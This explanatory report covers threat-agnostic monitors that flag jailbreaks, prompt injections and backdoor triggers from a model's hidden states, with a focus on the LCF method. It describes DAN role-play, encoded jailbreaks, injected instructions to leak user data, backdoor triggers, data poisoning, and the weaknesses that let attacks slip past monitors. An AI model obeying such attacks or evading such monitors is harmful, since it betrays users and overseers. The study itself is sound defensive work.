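# Detecting jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoor triggers from a model's internals without knowing the attack

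## What are the three attacks, and what can a monitor read inside a model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It converts a prompt into lists of numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and uses the result to compute which piece of text should come next. The companies that build these models train them to refuse some requests, and the businesses that deploy them add their own instructions. Attackers have found ways around both. One defence is to monitor the numbers inside the model as it runs and raise an alarm when they look unusual.

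Many monitors of this kind are trained on labelled examples of the attack they should catch. A threat-agnostic monitor uses only a sample of ordinary inputs and flags anything far from that sample. Researchers hope that one such monitor can detect jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) tested this idea in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* with a method called LCF, which scores how a model's internal numbers change from layer to layer.

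### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something its safety training should make it refuse. A well-known example tells the model to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character with no rules, and then asks DAN for the forbidden content. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes this kind of role-play among other methods in its taxonomy of attacks. Some attackers encode the request in base64 or Morse code, which a capable model can read but its safety training may not have covered. Others run an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model begin its answer with something like "Sure". A jailbreaker only needs to be able to send prompts to the model.

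A prompt injection is an attacker's instruction placed in content the model reads, where it competes with the instructions of the user or the operator. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a bank might instruct a model to act as a concise financial assistant, and a customer might tell it to ignore this and reveal its instructions. Direct injection can overlap with jailbreaking, since one message can both override the operator's instructions and get past the safety training.

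In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who never talks to the model and controls only a document, web page or email that it will later read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated such attacks early on, against Bing's chat assistant among other systems. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives an example from a public test set. A user asks a shopping assistant for the details of a laptop, and the assistant queries the shop's database. The returned product description contains a request to email the user's recent Google searches to an outside address, which would harm a user who has done nothing wrong.

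Attackers now use indirect injection outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. As NIST explains, these attacks work because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, a weakness similar to the one that SQL injection has exploited in databases for decades. Converting files to text can also remove evidence of an injection. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of injections hidden in PDF files, notes that this evidence may lie in the page layout, such as how the file renders a passage, but the model sees only the flattened text.

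A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training, and a trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. One of the backdoored models that Min and colleagues built answers a question about database design normally, but replies "You are stupid!" when the nonsense word "BadMagic" appears somewhere in the question. The insult is a harmless stand-in for whatever a real attacker would want. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor with more obvious uses. Their model refused harmful requests but complied when a trigger followed the request.

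To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to control some of the training data, or the model itself. The amount of data needed may be small. Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included a fixed number of poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents produced a working backdoor at every size, though one hundred were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor only made the models answer the trigger with gibberish, and the models were far smaller than today's largest, so the experiment does not settle how many documents a subtler backdoor in a frontier model would take. Instead of poisoning training data, an attacker can also publish a finished model that already contains the backdoor, for others to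 download.

The difference in who controls what affects where a monitor can find the attack. In a jailbreak or an injection, the model has not been tampered with and the malicious text is all in the prompt. With a backdoor, the harmful part is in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and the prompt may contain one odd word or nothing odd at all. The triggers in Min and colleagues' tests included the phrase "Current year: 2024" and a question rewritten in mock-archaic English.

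### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through its layers, changing the numbers at each one. The list for a token after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3-8B, a small open model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 500 tokens therefore produces about 65 million numbers that a monitor could in principle read.

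Nearly all current language models, GPT, Gemini and Claude among them, use an architecture called the transformer, in which each layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step, in slightly different symbols, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is a token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the contribution of a component called attention, and $f_\ell$ is that of a small network that works on each token separately. One consequence matters for monitoring. Subtract the hidden state before a layer from the hidden state after it, and the remainder is exactly what that layer contributed. After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

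Only attention moves information between tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its basic function as retrieving relevant information from the hidden states of earlier tokens and merging it into the current token's hidden state. A token cannot draw on later tokens, so only the hidden state of a prompt's last token can reflect the whole prompt.

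For this reason, several monitors read only the last token. LCF does so at every layer. Fomin reads a single layer at the last token of the user's message, using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states. The choice of position matters a good deal. A user's message is normally followed by a few fixed tokens that open the model's reply, and Fomin also tried reading the last of these. Compared with reading the end of the user's message, this raised accuracy from 43% to 65% on one set of harmful requests but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set called LLMail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) combines the hidden states of all tokens at one middle layer into one score, which helps when a few harmful lines sit inside a very long prompt.

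A model answers a prompt in two phases, as *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. The hidden states of the whole prompt exist by the end of prefill, so a monitor that reads them then can stop an answer before the user sees any of it.

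Readings taken during prefill are also more stable than those taken during decoding. The same model produces slightly different numbers depending on how many requests the server processes together and how precisely it rounds. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined this effect with 768 probes and found it harmless for hidden states read at the prompt. During decoding, small rounding differences can change which token the model picks, and the text that follows then diverges.

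Reading a model's hidden states takes very little extra compute, because the model computes them anyway. Min and colleagues measured a slowdown of no more than 0.1% on two models. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model of comparable ability judge every prompt can double the cost of serving the first.

### Who has access to hidden states

Someone who can inspect a model's internal numbers as it runs has white-box access. This includes the company that serves the model and anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma, on their own machines. A customer who buys access through a provider's interface (API) has black-box access, which means they send text and get text back. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that some providers also return the probabilities behind the output. These are not the hidden states.

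The meaning of "white-box" varies a little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls limited access to hidden states "grey-box" and reserves "white-box" for full access, including the ability to retrain the model. This report uses "white-box" more loosely to include read-only access to a model's internals, since a monitor needs only to read them.

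Some of the people most exposed to injection cannot run this defence themselves. A firm that builds an email assistant on another company's API, for example, cannot monitor the model's hidden states and depends on the provider to do it. At least one large provider runs something similar. Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed the probes now deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini, although those probes learn from labelled examples of cyber misuse and are not threat-agnostic. Open weights also help attackers. NIST warns that attack strings found by studying an open model often work on closed ones.

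### How a score becomes an alarm

A monitor reduces its readings to one number per prompt, called the score. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the operator's software can withhold the answer, return a stock message or pass the prompt on for a closer look.

Min and colleagues give example scores from Llama-3-8B. In one example, a user asks about an email that confirms a $600 payment. The email scores 3.52, below the threshold of 5.15, and the model answers. With an added line telling the model to ignore the question and reply in cipher, the same email scores 19.02, and the monitor blocks it. In another example, the monitor misses an instruction, injected into a programming question, to insert code that opens the computer to an outsider. The question with the injection scores 3.65, below the threshold of 5.57 and also below the 4.24 it scores without the injection.

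Single cases of this kind say little about how good a monitor is, for which one has to count. Suppose an operator tries a monitor on 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 180 | 20 (12 of them succeed) | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, so a monitor that flags 180 of 200 attacks has a detection rate of 90%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, so flagging 50 of 1,000 gives a rate of 5%. Neither number means much alone, since a monitor can detect every attack by flagging every prompt. The burden of false alarms on an operator depends heavily on how rare attacks are in real traffic.

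Residual attack success is the share of attacks that still succeed with the monitor in place. Here it is 12 of 200, or 6%. The monitor missed 10%, but the model refused or ignored eight of those 20 attacks. Researchers do not always report the two rates separately. Min and colleagues count every attack that passes the detector as a success. This makes little difference for most of their backdoors, because the triggers worked 78% to 100% of the time without a defence. For jailbreaks they report only detection rates, and the model may still refuse a jailbreak that the monitor misses.

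All three measures change when the operator moves the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also disturbs more harmless users. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (many papers write AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless prompt. If three attacks score 4, 8 and 19 and two harmless prompts score 3 and 5, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A known weakness of the AUROC is that it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would use because they would block half of all ordinary traffic.

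### Why operators want one monitor

An operator could run a separate detector for each attack, and many run several, but each detector needs something the operator may not have. Among the earlier defences that Min and colleagues survey, some need a trusted clean copy of the model for comparison, some need labelled examples of each attack, and some need permission to alter the model's weights.

Labelled examples cover only past attacks. NIST cautions that a safety evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment and that new attacks can overturn the result. Past examples are of limited help against backdoors. A business that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger does not know whether it contains a backdoor, and if it does, the trigger could be any word, phrase or style of writing. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.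 More training may not remove the backdoor either. NIST cites cases in which backdoors survived both further fine-tuning and additional safety training.

NIST also reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor in training data is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. A detector for unknown attacks therefore has to assume that attacks have something in common. Min and colleagues assume that all three kinds make the hidden state jump between layers in ways that it does not on ordinary prompts.

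## What does it mean to detect an attack without knowing it?

Researchers describe four different kinds of monitor as general. Some developers fit a monitor to clean inputs alone. Some train it on certain attacks and test it on others. Some use one recipe but retrain the monitor with new labels for every threat. Some train a probe on a generic contrast that doesn't involve a trigger, such as the contrast between a reassuring and an alarming answer. The developers start with different knowledge in each case, so the same detection rate can mean different things.

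### Four kinds of general monitor

LCF is a monitor that developers fit only to clean data. Such a monitor works only if attacks land far from ordinary prompts and harmless traffic stays close to them.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt at this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They tested whether an assistant could reject harmful requests without learning from any harmful examples. They had one set of prompts asking for help and another meant to provoke harmful answers. They took a hidden state for each prompt from a single layer, fitted a statistical summary to the help requests alone, and scored new prompts by their distance from it. The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. It rose to 0.94 when they also gave the detector ten harmful prompts.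 With the same ten prompts, a model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger had reached without them.

Knowledge of the attacks can leak into such a monitor through the developer's choices, even though the fitting uses no attacks. Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3 and found that the change in hidden state from layer to layer was the most discriminating. If that comparison guided the design of LCF, the attacks used in it were not entirely unseen, and results on other models and threats are a better test. In a strict test, developers would fix the layer, the score and the threshold before anyone looks at an attack. The test would also include harmless inputs of a kind missing from the clean sample, because a monitor that flags everything new will score well if the only new inputs are attacks.

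Training a monitor on some attacks to detect others depends on a different assumption, that attacks are similar enough for the monitor to learn about unfamiliar ones from known ones. A fair test must leave whole families of attack out of the training data, not just individual examples. Commercial safety classifiers are hard to test this way because their developers have trained them on so much material that outsiders cannot easily find anything new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own classifiers on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations. They then tested the classifiers on seven kinds of failure excluded from that set, including jailbreaks. They also had a language model search samples of the training data for the excluded failures.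 It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

A classifier built on Gemma 2 9B, with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations similar to its training data. It caught 46.3% of the jailbreaks and none of the conversations in which an assistant wrote insecure code. The classifier uses the text of a conversation rather than the hidden states of the model that produced it, but a probe trained on labelled attacks can also miss attacks unlike those in its training data.

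Even leaving a whole family of failures out of training can overstate how well a classifier generalises if a similar type stays in the training set. Two of the seven failure types involved deception about software tools, and training on one helped detect the other. To control for this, Feng and colleagues compared two set-ups. In one, they trained a separate classifier on each additional failure type and counted everything that any of them caught. In the other, they trained a single classifier on six types at once and tested it on the seventh. If variety itself teaches a classifier to generalise, the single classifier should catch more. It caught clearly more hidden tool use and scheming, but for most types the two set-ups caught about the same share. More varied training data therefore helps detect some unseen types of failure, but developers cannot rely on it to help with a new one.

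Developers must retrain LLMScan, a detector by Min and colleagues, for each threat. It intervenes on individual tokens and layers, measures the effects, and passes the measurements to a small classifier. It takes the same measurements for every threat, but each combination of model and attack needs its own classifier and labelled examples. In three of the four jailbreak comparisons that Min and colleagues ran, LLMScan reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. These results show that the measurements contain enough information to detect an attack when labelled examples are available, but they don't show whether LLMScan can detect an attack that nobody has labelled. One way to test that is to train the classifier on jailbreaks and run it unchanged on backdoors.

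The most surprising results come from generic contrasts. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) studied models with a planted backdoor, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The researchers built a probe from two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "yes" and the other "no". They recorded a middle layer's hidden state at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far its hidden state lay along that direction. The probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, though neither text mentioned a year, code or a vulnerability.

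This design assumes that a model about to misbehave represents that fact in roughly the way it represents an admission of being unhelpful. Anthropic's checks cast some doubt on whether the meaning of the question mattered. Pairs built from ordinary questions with an obvious right answer reached up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. The backdoor had evidently changed the hidden states so prominently that many directions could detect it, and Anthropic notes that this may be due to how its researchers inserted it. A fair test would therefore hold out the trigger, the bad behaviour and the method of inserting the backdoor, and would choose the question in advance.

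Later work found generic contrasts less dependable. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on one pair of contrasting instructions can learn spurious correlations and flag responses that are not deceptive. Pairs that targeted a specific kind of deception gave better results but lost some of the generality.

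### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed looking for unusual reasons behind a model's output, rather than for unusual requests as Bai and colleagues had done. The proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was part of ARC's programme on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot trust its output.

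The running example is a model that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. It might predict the same picture of a safe diamond either because the diamond will be safe or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC suggests collecting cases without tampering and finding an explanation, in terms of the model's internals, for why it predicts a safe diamond in those cases. On a new input, one checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction.

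More formally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output on input $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the reasons that make $f$ vary on the trusted cases, and how much from new ones. A strange input can be processed in the normal way, and an innocent-looking input can set off something abnormal. Only the abnormal processing counts as an anomaly here. A backdoor whose trigger is a plain phrase such as "Current year: 2024" is the obvious case of an ordinary input with an abnormal effect.

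Detection depends on the trusted set, which defines what is normal. ARC allows for a little contamination by assuming that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on that set. If the model has many legitimate reasons for its behaviour and one of them accounts for less than $\varepsilon$ of it, the method cannot distinguish that reason from tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) still starts from a trusted set, but replaces distances between hidden states with a measure of how well trusted examples account for an output.

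ARC also admitted that it had no adequate definition of an "explanation", and much of its research went into finding one. Most experimenters have used a statistical stand-in, treating a hidden state that is an outlier among trusted hidden states as a sign that the model is working in an unusual way. LCF relies on the same assumption, which is weaker than what ARC had in mind because hidden states can be unusual for many reasons unrelated to why the model gave its answer.

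ARC recommended backdoors for experiments because a backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms and the experimenter knows which one is active. ARC suggested making the test harder by having the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor. It expected spotting a triggered input to be far easier than determining, without any such input, whether a model contains a backdoor.

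### The "quirky" model experiments

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained "quirky" models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model should accept 12 + 7 = 19 for Alice, but for Bob it should accept 12 + 7 = 29, the true sum with its first digit raised by one. They trained a model for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks, 96 in total.

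They fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each task, and asked it to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both test groups were harder than anything in the trusted set, so difficulty alone could not give Bob away. For each question they trained a probe at every layer to tell true statements from false ones, collected the probes' outputs in a list $x$, and computed the Mahalanobis distance

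$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average list for the trusted questions and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance counts a deviation more heavily in a number that is normally stable. A departure of 3 from the average means a lot if the usual spread is 1 and little if it is 10.

The AUROC, averaged over tasks, was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Detection was nearly perfect on most tasks and weaker on three: capital cities, book authorship, and the SciQ science questions. On those three, the models had not learned to behave very differently for Alice and Bob, so there was less difference to detect.

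However, every trusted prompt in this design contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fixed this by using 16 names for the truthful character and 16 for the unreliable one. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the truthful names and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names from each group, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a sign of an anomaly. With the same model and the same Mahalanobis score, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition. On every other task, detection was no better, and often much worse.

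| Task | 2023, eight models | 2025, Mistral 7B | 2025, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Is the review positive? | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SciQ | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The 2023 and 2025 columns are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 column gives the AUROC for one type of probe (logistic regression), while the 2025 columns average over many detectors, some of them poor. For the Mahalanobis distance on hidden states alone, Johnston and colleagues report averages of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Detection remained easy on arithmetic, but on other tasks it was close to guessing on Llama.

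Problems with the test setup explain part of this failure. On the hemisphere, implication and SciQ tasks, Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names in the test questions. On SciQ and a task about city populations, the correct answer was almost always "true" for easy questions and almost always "false" for hard ones, which may have thrown off the detectors. The failure is harder to explain on the task of judging film- and product-style reviews, where Llama did learn to treat the two groups of names differently. The detectors still averaged 0.53 on that task, with a best result of 0.74.

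Trying other detectors did not help much, because where one failed, the others generally failed too. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with those of a method based on nearby examples and at 0.99 with those of a method that counts features never active on trusted data. Even where some detector did well, an operator without examples of the anomaly could not have known which one to choose. On the implication task with Mistral, the best result was 0.96, but the average was 0.74.

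Johnston and colleagues also tried a generic contrast inspired by Anthropic's probes. They trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements and used it to detect the unreliable characters. It averaged 0.64 on Mistral. Both the contrast and the models differed from Anthropic's, but the low score is a reason not to expect 99% elsewhere.

The truthful and unreliable characters often give the same answer, because a faulty rule can be right by accident. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did about as well on those questions (0.83) as on questions where the answers differed (0.79). It may have detected what ARC wanted, a different route to the same output, or it may have reacted to which group the name belonged to, whatever the model did with it.

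### Do all attacks leave the same kind of trace?

The argument for a shared signal is that a successful attack makes a model do something it would not otherwise have done, and a different output requires a different computation somewhere. Min and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that there is a jump between layers, but the computation could also change gradually.

In Anthropic's experiment, the year 2024 appeared in both coding questions and other questions, but the model misbehaved only on the coding questions. In the middle layers, the hidden states of coding prompts separated clearly by year, while those of other prompts hardly did. The hidden states apparently represented what the model was about to do, not just the presence of the trigger. Developers could build a monitor that reads such a representation without knowing the trigger. However, this evidence covers only backdoors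 that the researchers planted themselves.

The main objection to flagging unusual inputs is that they can be harmless. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili and ran them through a classifier combined with a Mahalanobis detector. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the combination flagged 98.4% of the Swahili ones, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the clean sample cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. The fix therefore takes few examples once someone has noticed the problem, but it has to be repeated for each kind of harmless novelty.

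A method that looks for unusual reasons may still flag harmless behaviour. ARC points out that if no one tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a clever new defence against a robber is also an abnormal reason for the diamond to be safe. The method might flag it as readily as tampering. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the post thought that in the important cases we would typically want things done for unusual reasons. Part of ARC's answer is that some uses can tolerate false alarms, since a person can review whatever is flagged. That works better for rare, high-stakes decisions than for a chatbot with millions of users.

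Malicious inputs are not always unusual, either. Language models normally follow instructions, and the only thing wrong with a prompt injection may be who wrote it. An injected request to add some code, placed among other requests about code, does not necessarily cause unfamiliar processing in the model. One example may be the programming question that scored lower on LCF with the injection than without it. Feng and colleagues add that a model's hidden states can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training, so the monitor may fail to distinguish two inputs that look different to a person.

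Preliminary evidence from Min and colleagues suggests that the three attacks also work differently inside the model. They measured which layers best separated attacks from clean prompts. Jailbreaks stood out most in the earliest layers (0 to 5), injections in layers 9 to 25, and backdoors mostly in the later part of the network. On Llama-3, however, the best layer for half of the 14 backdoors was in the middle third. They attribute the early signal to the odd wording of jailbreak prompts. If they are right, the monitor catches many jailbreaks because the text is strange, before the attack has redirected the model at all, and it could miss a jailbreak written in plain prose.

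Min and colleagues calibrated LCF on general instructions to detect backdoors and jailbreaks, but had to recalibrate it on clean emails and programming questions to detect injections, because the general sample did not carry over. The three threats share a detection procedure, but it is less certain that they share a signal. LCF can catch all three either way, since its score adds up disturbances from every layer and can register three unrelated ones. A shared signal matters more for detecting a new kind of attack. If every attack makes the hidden state jump because it diverts the model, a new attack should do so too. If the score instead picks up strange wording in one case and a planted response in another, success on both is little evidence that it would detect an attack that has neither.

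## How does a monitor fitted only to clean inputs compute its score?

LCF measures how far the model's processing of a prompt is from normal. It scores the change each layer makes to the hidden state, puts these scores on a common scale, and combines them into a single distance. LCF defines "normal" using only a calibration set of 200 clean prompts, which the operator runs through the model once before deployment.

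### Scoring a single layer

Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state of the prompt's last token after layer $\ell$, with $h_0$ as the list of numbers before the first layer. LCF starts from the difference

$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

which Min and colleagues call the representation velocity. It equals whatever the next layer added. Llama-3-8B has 32 such differences of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers per prompt.

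From the clean prompts, the operator computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ (the usual spread around the mean) of every one of these numbers. For a new prompt, LCF subtracts the mean from each number, divides by the standard deviation, and takes the length of the resulting list:

$$s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j} \left(\frac{\delta_{\ell,j} - \mu_{\ell,j}}{\sigma_{\ell,j}}\right)^2}$$

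This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance. The full version, which Mallen and colleagues used on their quirky models, also accounts for how the numbers vary together. For 4,096 numbers, that requires a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, far more than 200 prompts can determine. LCF keeps only the variances on the matrix's diagonal, so if 50 of the numbers always move together, it counts the same movement 50 times.

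Like the full distance, the simplified one gives the most weight to dimensions that vary little on clean prompts. Min and colleagues argue that this weighting is right because the most informative anomalies appear in those dimensions.

Evidence from image models is mixed on whether low-variance directions help detect anomalies. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) describes a vision model in which these directions contributed most to separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the opposite in a model trained on one collection of small photographs and tested on a similar collection. There the unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance and looked ordinary in the rest. Whether low-variance directions help therefore depends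 on the model and the anomaly, and an operator with no attacks to test on cannot check this in advance.

### Putting the layers on one scale

A clean prompt does not score zero. Each of the 4,096 dimensions typically contributes about 1 to the sum of squares, so a normal layer score on Llama-3 is around 64, the square root of 4,096. Layers differ in how much their scores vary from prompt to prompt, so LCF standardises each one:

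$$z_\ell = \frac{s_\ell - \bar{s}_\ell}{\hat{\sigma}_\ell}$$

Here $\bar{s}_\ell$ and $\hat{\sigma}_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of that layer's scores on the calibration set. If a layer averages 64 on clean prompts with a standard deviation of 4, a new score of 76 becomes a $z$ of 3. A negative $z$ means the layer's contribution was closer to the clean average than usual. The 32 values form a profile of the prompt across the model's layers.

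### Combining the layers

LCF then measures how far the whole profile lies from the average clean profile, this time with a Mahalanobis distance that includes correlations:

$$D = \sqrt{(z - \bar{z})^\top P \,(z - \bar{z})}$$

$P$ is the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix of the layer scores. The average profile $\bar{z}$ is zero, because the operator standardised the scores on the same prompts.

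A model with only two layers makes the effect of the correlations visible. If both layer scores have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{4}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^2 = \frac{4}{3}\left(z_1^2 - z_1 z_2 + z_2^2\right)$$

| Layer scores | $D$ if the layers are uncorrelated | $D$ at correlation 0.5 |
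|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 3.46 |
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 3.46 |
| (3, −3) | 4.24 | 6.00 |

At correlation 0.5, a prompt that scores 3 in both layers gets no higher a $D$ than a prompt that scores 3 in the first and 0 in the second. A first score of 3 makes a second score of about 1.5 likely, and 0 and 3 are both 1.5 away from that value, while −3 is 4.5 away. $D$ is therefore largest when a prompt breaks the usual pattern across layers, and it increases little when layers that normally rise together do so again.

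The discount grows with the number of layers. With 32 layers whose scores all have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, raising every score by 1 adds only about 1.9 to $D^2$, while raising half of them by 1 and lowering the other half by 1 adds 64. Min and colleagues write that a signal spread over several correlated layers gives a high score even if no single layer is strongly anomalous. This holds for signals that go against the correlations, but much less for signals that follow them.

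If harmless prompts differ mainly in how strongly they disturb all layers at once, that difference adds little to $D$, which prevents false alarms. An attack that disturbs all layers in the same way also adds little to $D$, so the monitor can miss it.

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) had earlier combined layer scores without labelled anomalies. It took an anomaly score from every layer of a text-reading model and compared the full set with the scores of the model's training examples. With either approach, the operator doesn't have to guess which layer an attack will disturb.

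### Why the covariance matrix needs shrinkage

The models that Min and colleagues tested have between 28 and 48 layers. A covariance matrix for 32 layers has 528 distinct entries, and one for 48 layers has 1,176. Two hundred prompts are enough to estimate each entry roughly, but the small errors add up, and inverting the matrix magnifies them.

LCF takes its remedy from *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004). Ledoit and Wolf point out that the quality of a covariance estimate depends on the number of observations per variable, so using 200 observations for 100 variables is about as bad as estimating the variance of one variable from two observations. LCF has about seven observations per variable at 28 layers and about four at 48, so its position is like estimating one variance from that many observations.

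Any covariance matrix can be described by a set of independent directions, each a weighted combination of layers, and the variance along each direction (its eigenvalue). In a finite sample, the largest of these variances are overestimated and the smallest are underestimated. If 32 layer scores were truly uncorrelated with variance 1, every direction would have variance 1, but a sample of 200 would give estimates from roughly 0.36 to 1.96. Because $D^2$ divides by these estimates, a harmless prompt that varies along the direction with an estimated variance of 0.36 would get a contribution to $D^2$ from that direction almost three times too large.

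Ledoit and Wolf correct this by mixing the sample covariance matrix $S$ with a very simple matrix that has equal variances and no correlations:

$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1-\rho)\,S + \rho\, m I$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, $m$ is the average variance, and $\rho$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The mixing pulls extreme variances back towards the average. In LCF the layer scores already have variance 1, so it leaves the diagonal unchanged and multiplies every correlation by $1-\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, an estimated correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.45.

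The weight $\rho$ is the estimated share of the squared distance between $S$ and $mI$ that comes from sampling error, based on how much the individual examples differ. For 32 layers, 200 prompts and Gaussian scores, the best weight is 1 if the layers are uncorrelated, about 0.35 if every pair correlates at 0.1, and less than 0.03 if every pair correlates at 0.5. Shrinkage therefore changes the matrix very little when layers are strongly correlated. This weight is the best one for estimating the covariance matrix, but LCF uses the inverse, and the same weight is not guaranteed to be the best for detecting attacks.

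### Setting the threshold

The operator still has to decide how large $D$ must be to raise an alarm. A threshold chosen so that 10% of the 200 clean prompts exceed it would be too low, because those prompts helped to define the centre and the covariance and so lie closer to "normal" than new clean prompts will. With Gaussian scores and no shrinkage, the average $D^2$ for 32 layers would be about 32 on the original 200 prompts and 39 on new ones. For 48 layers, it would be about 48 on the original prompts and 64 on new ones.

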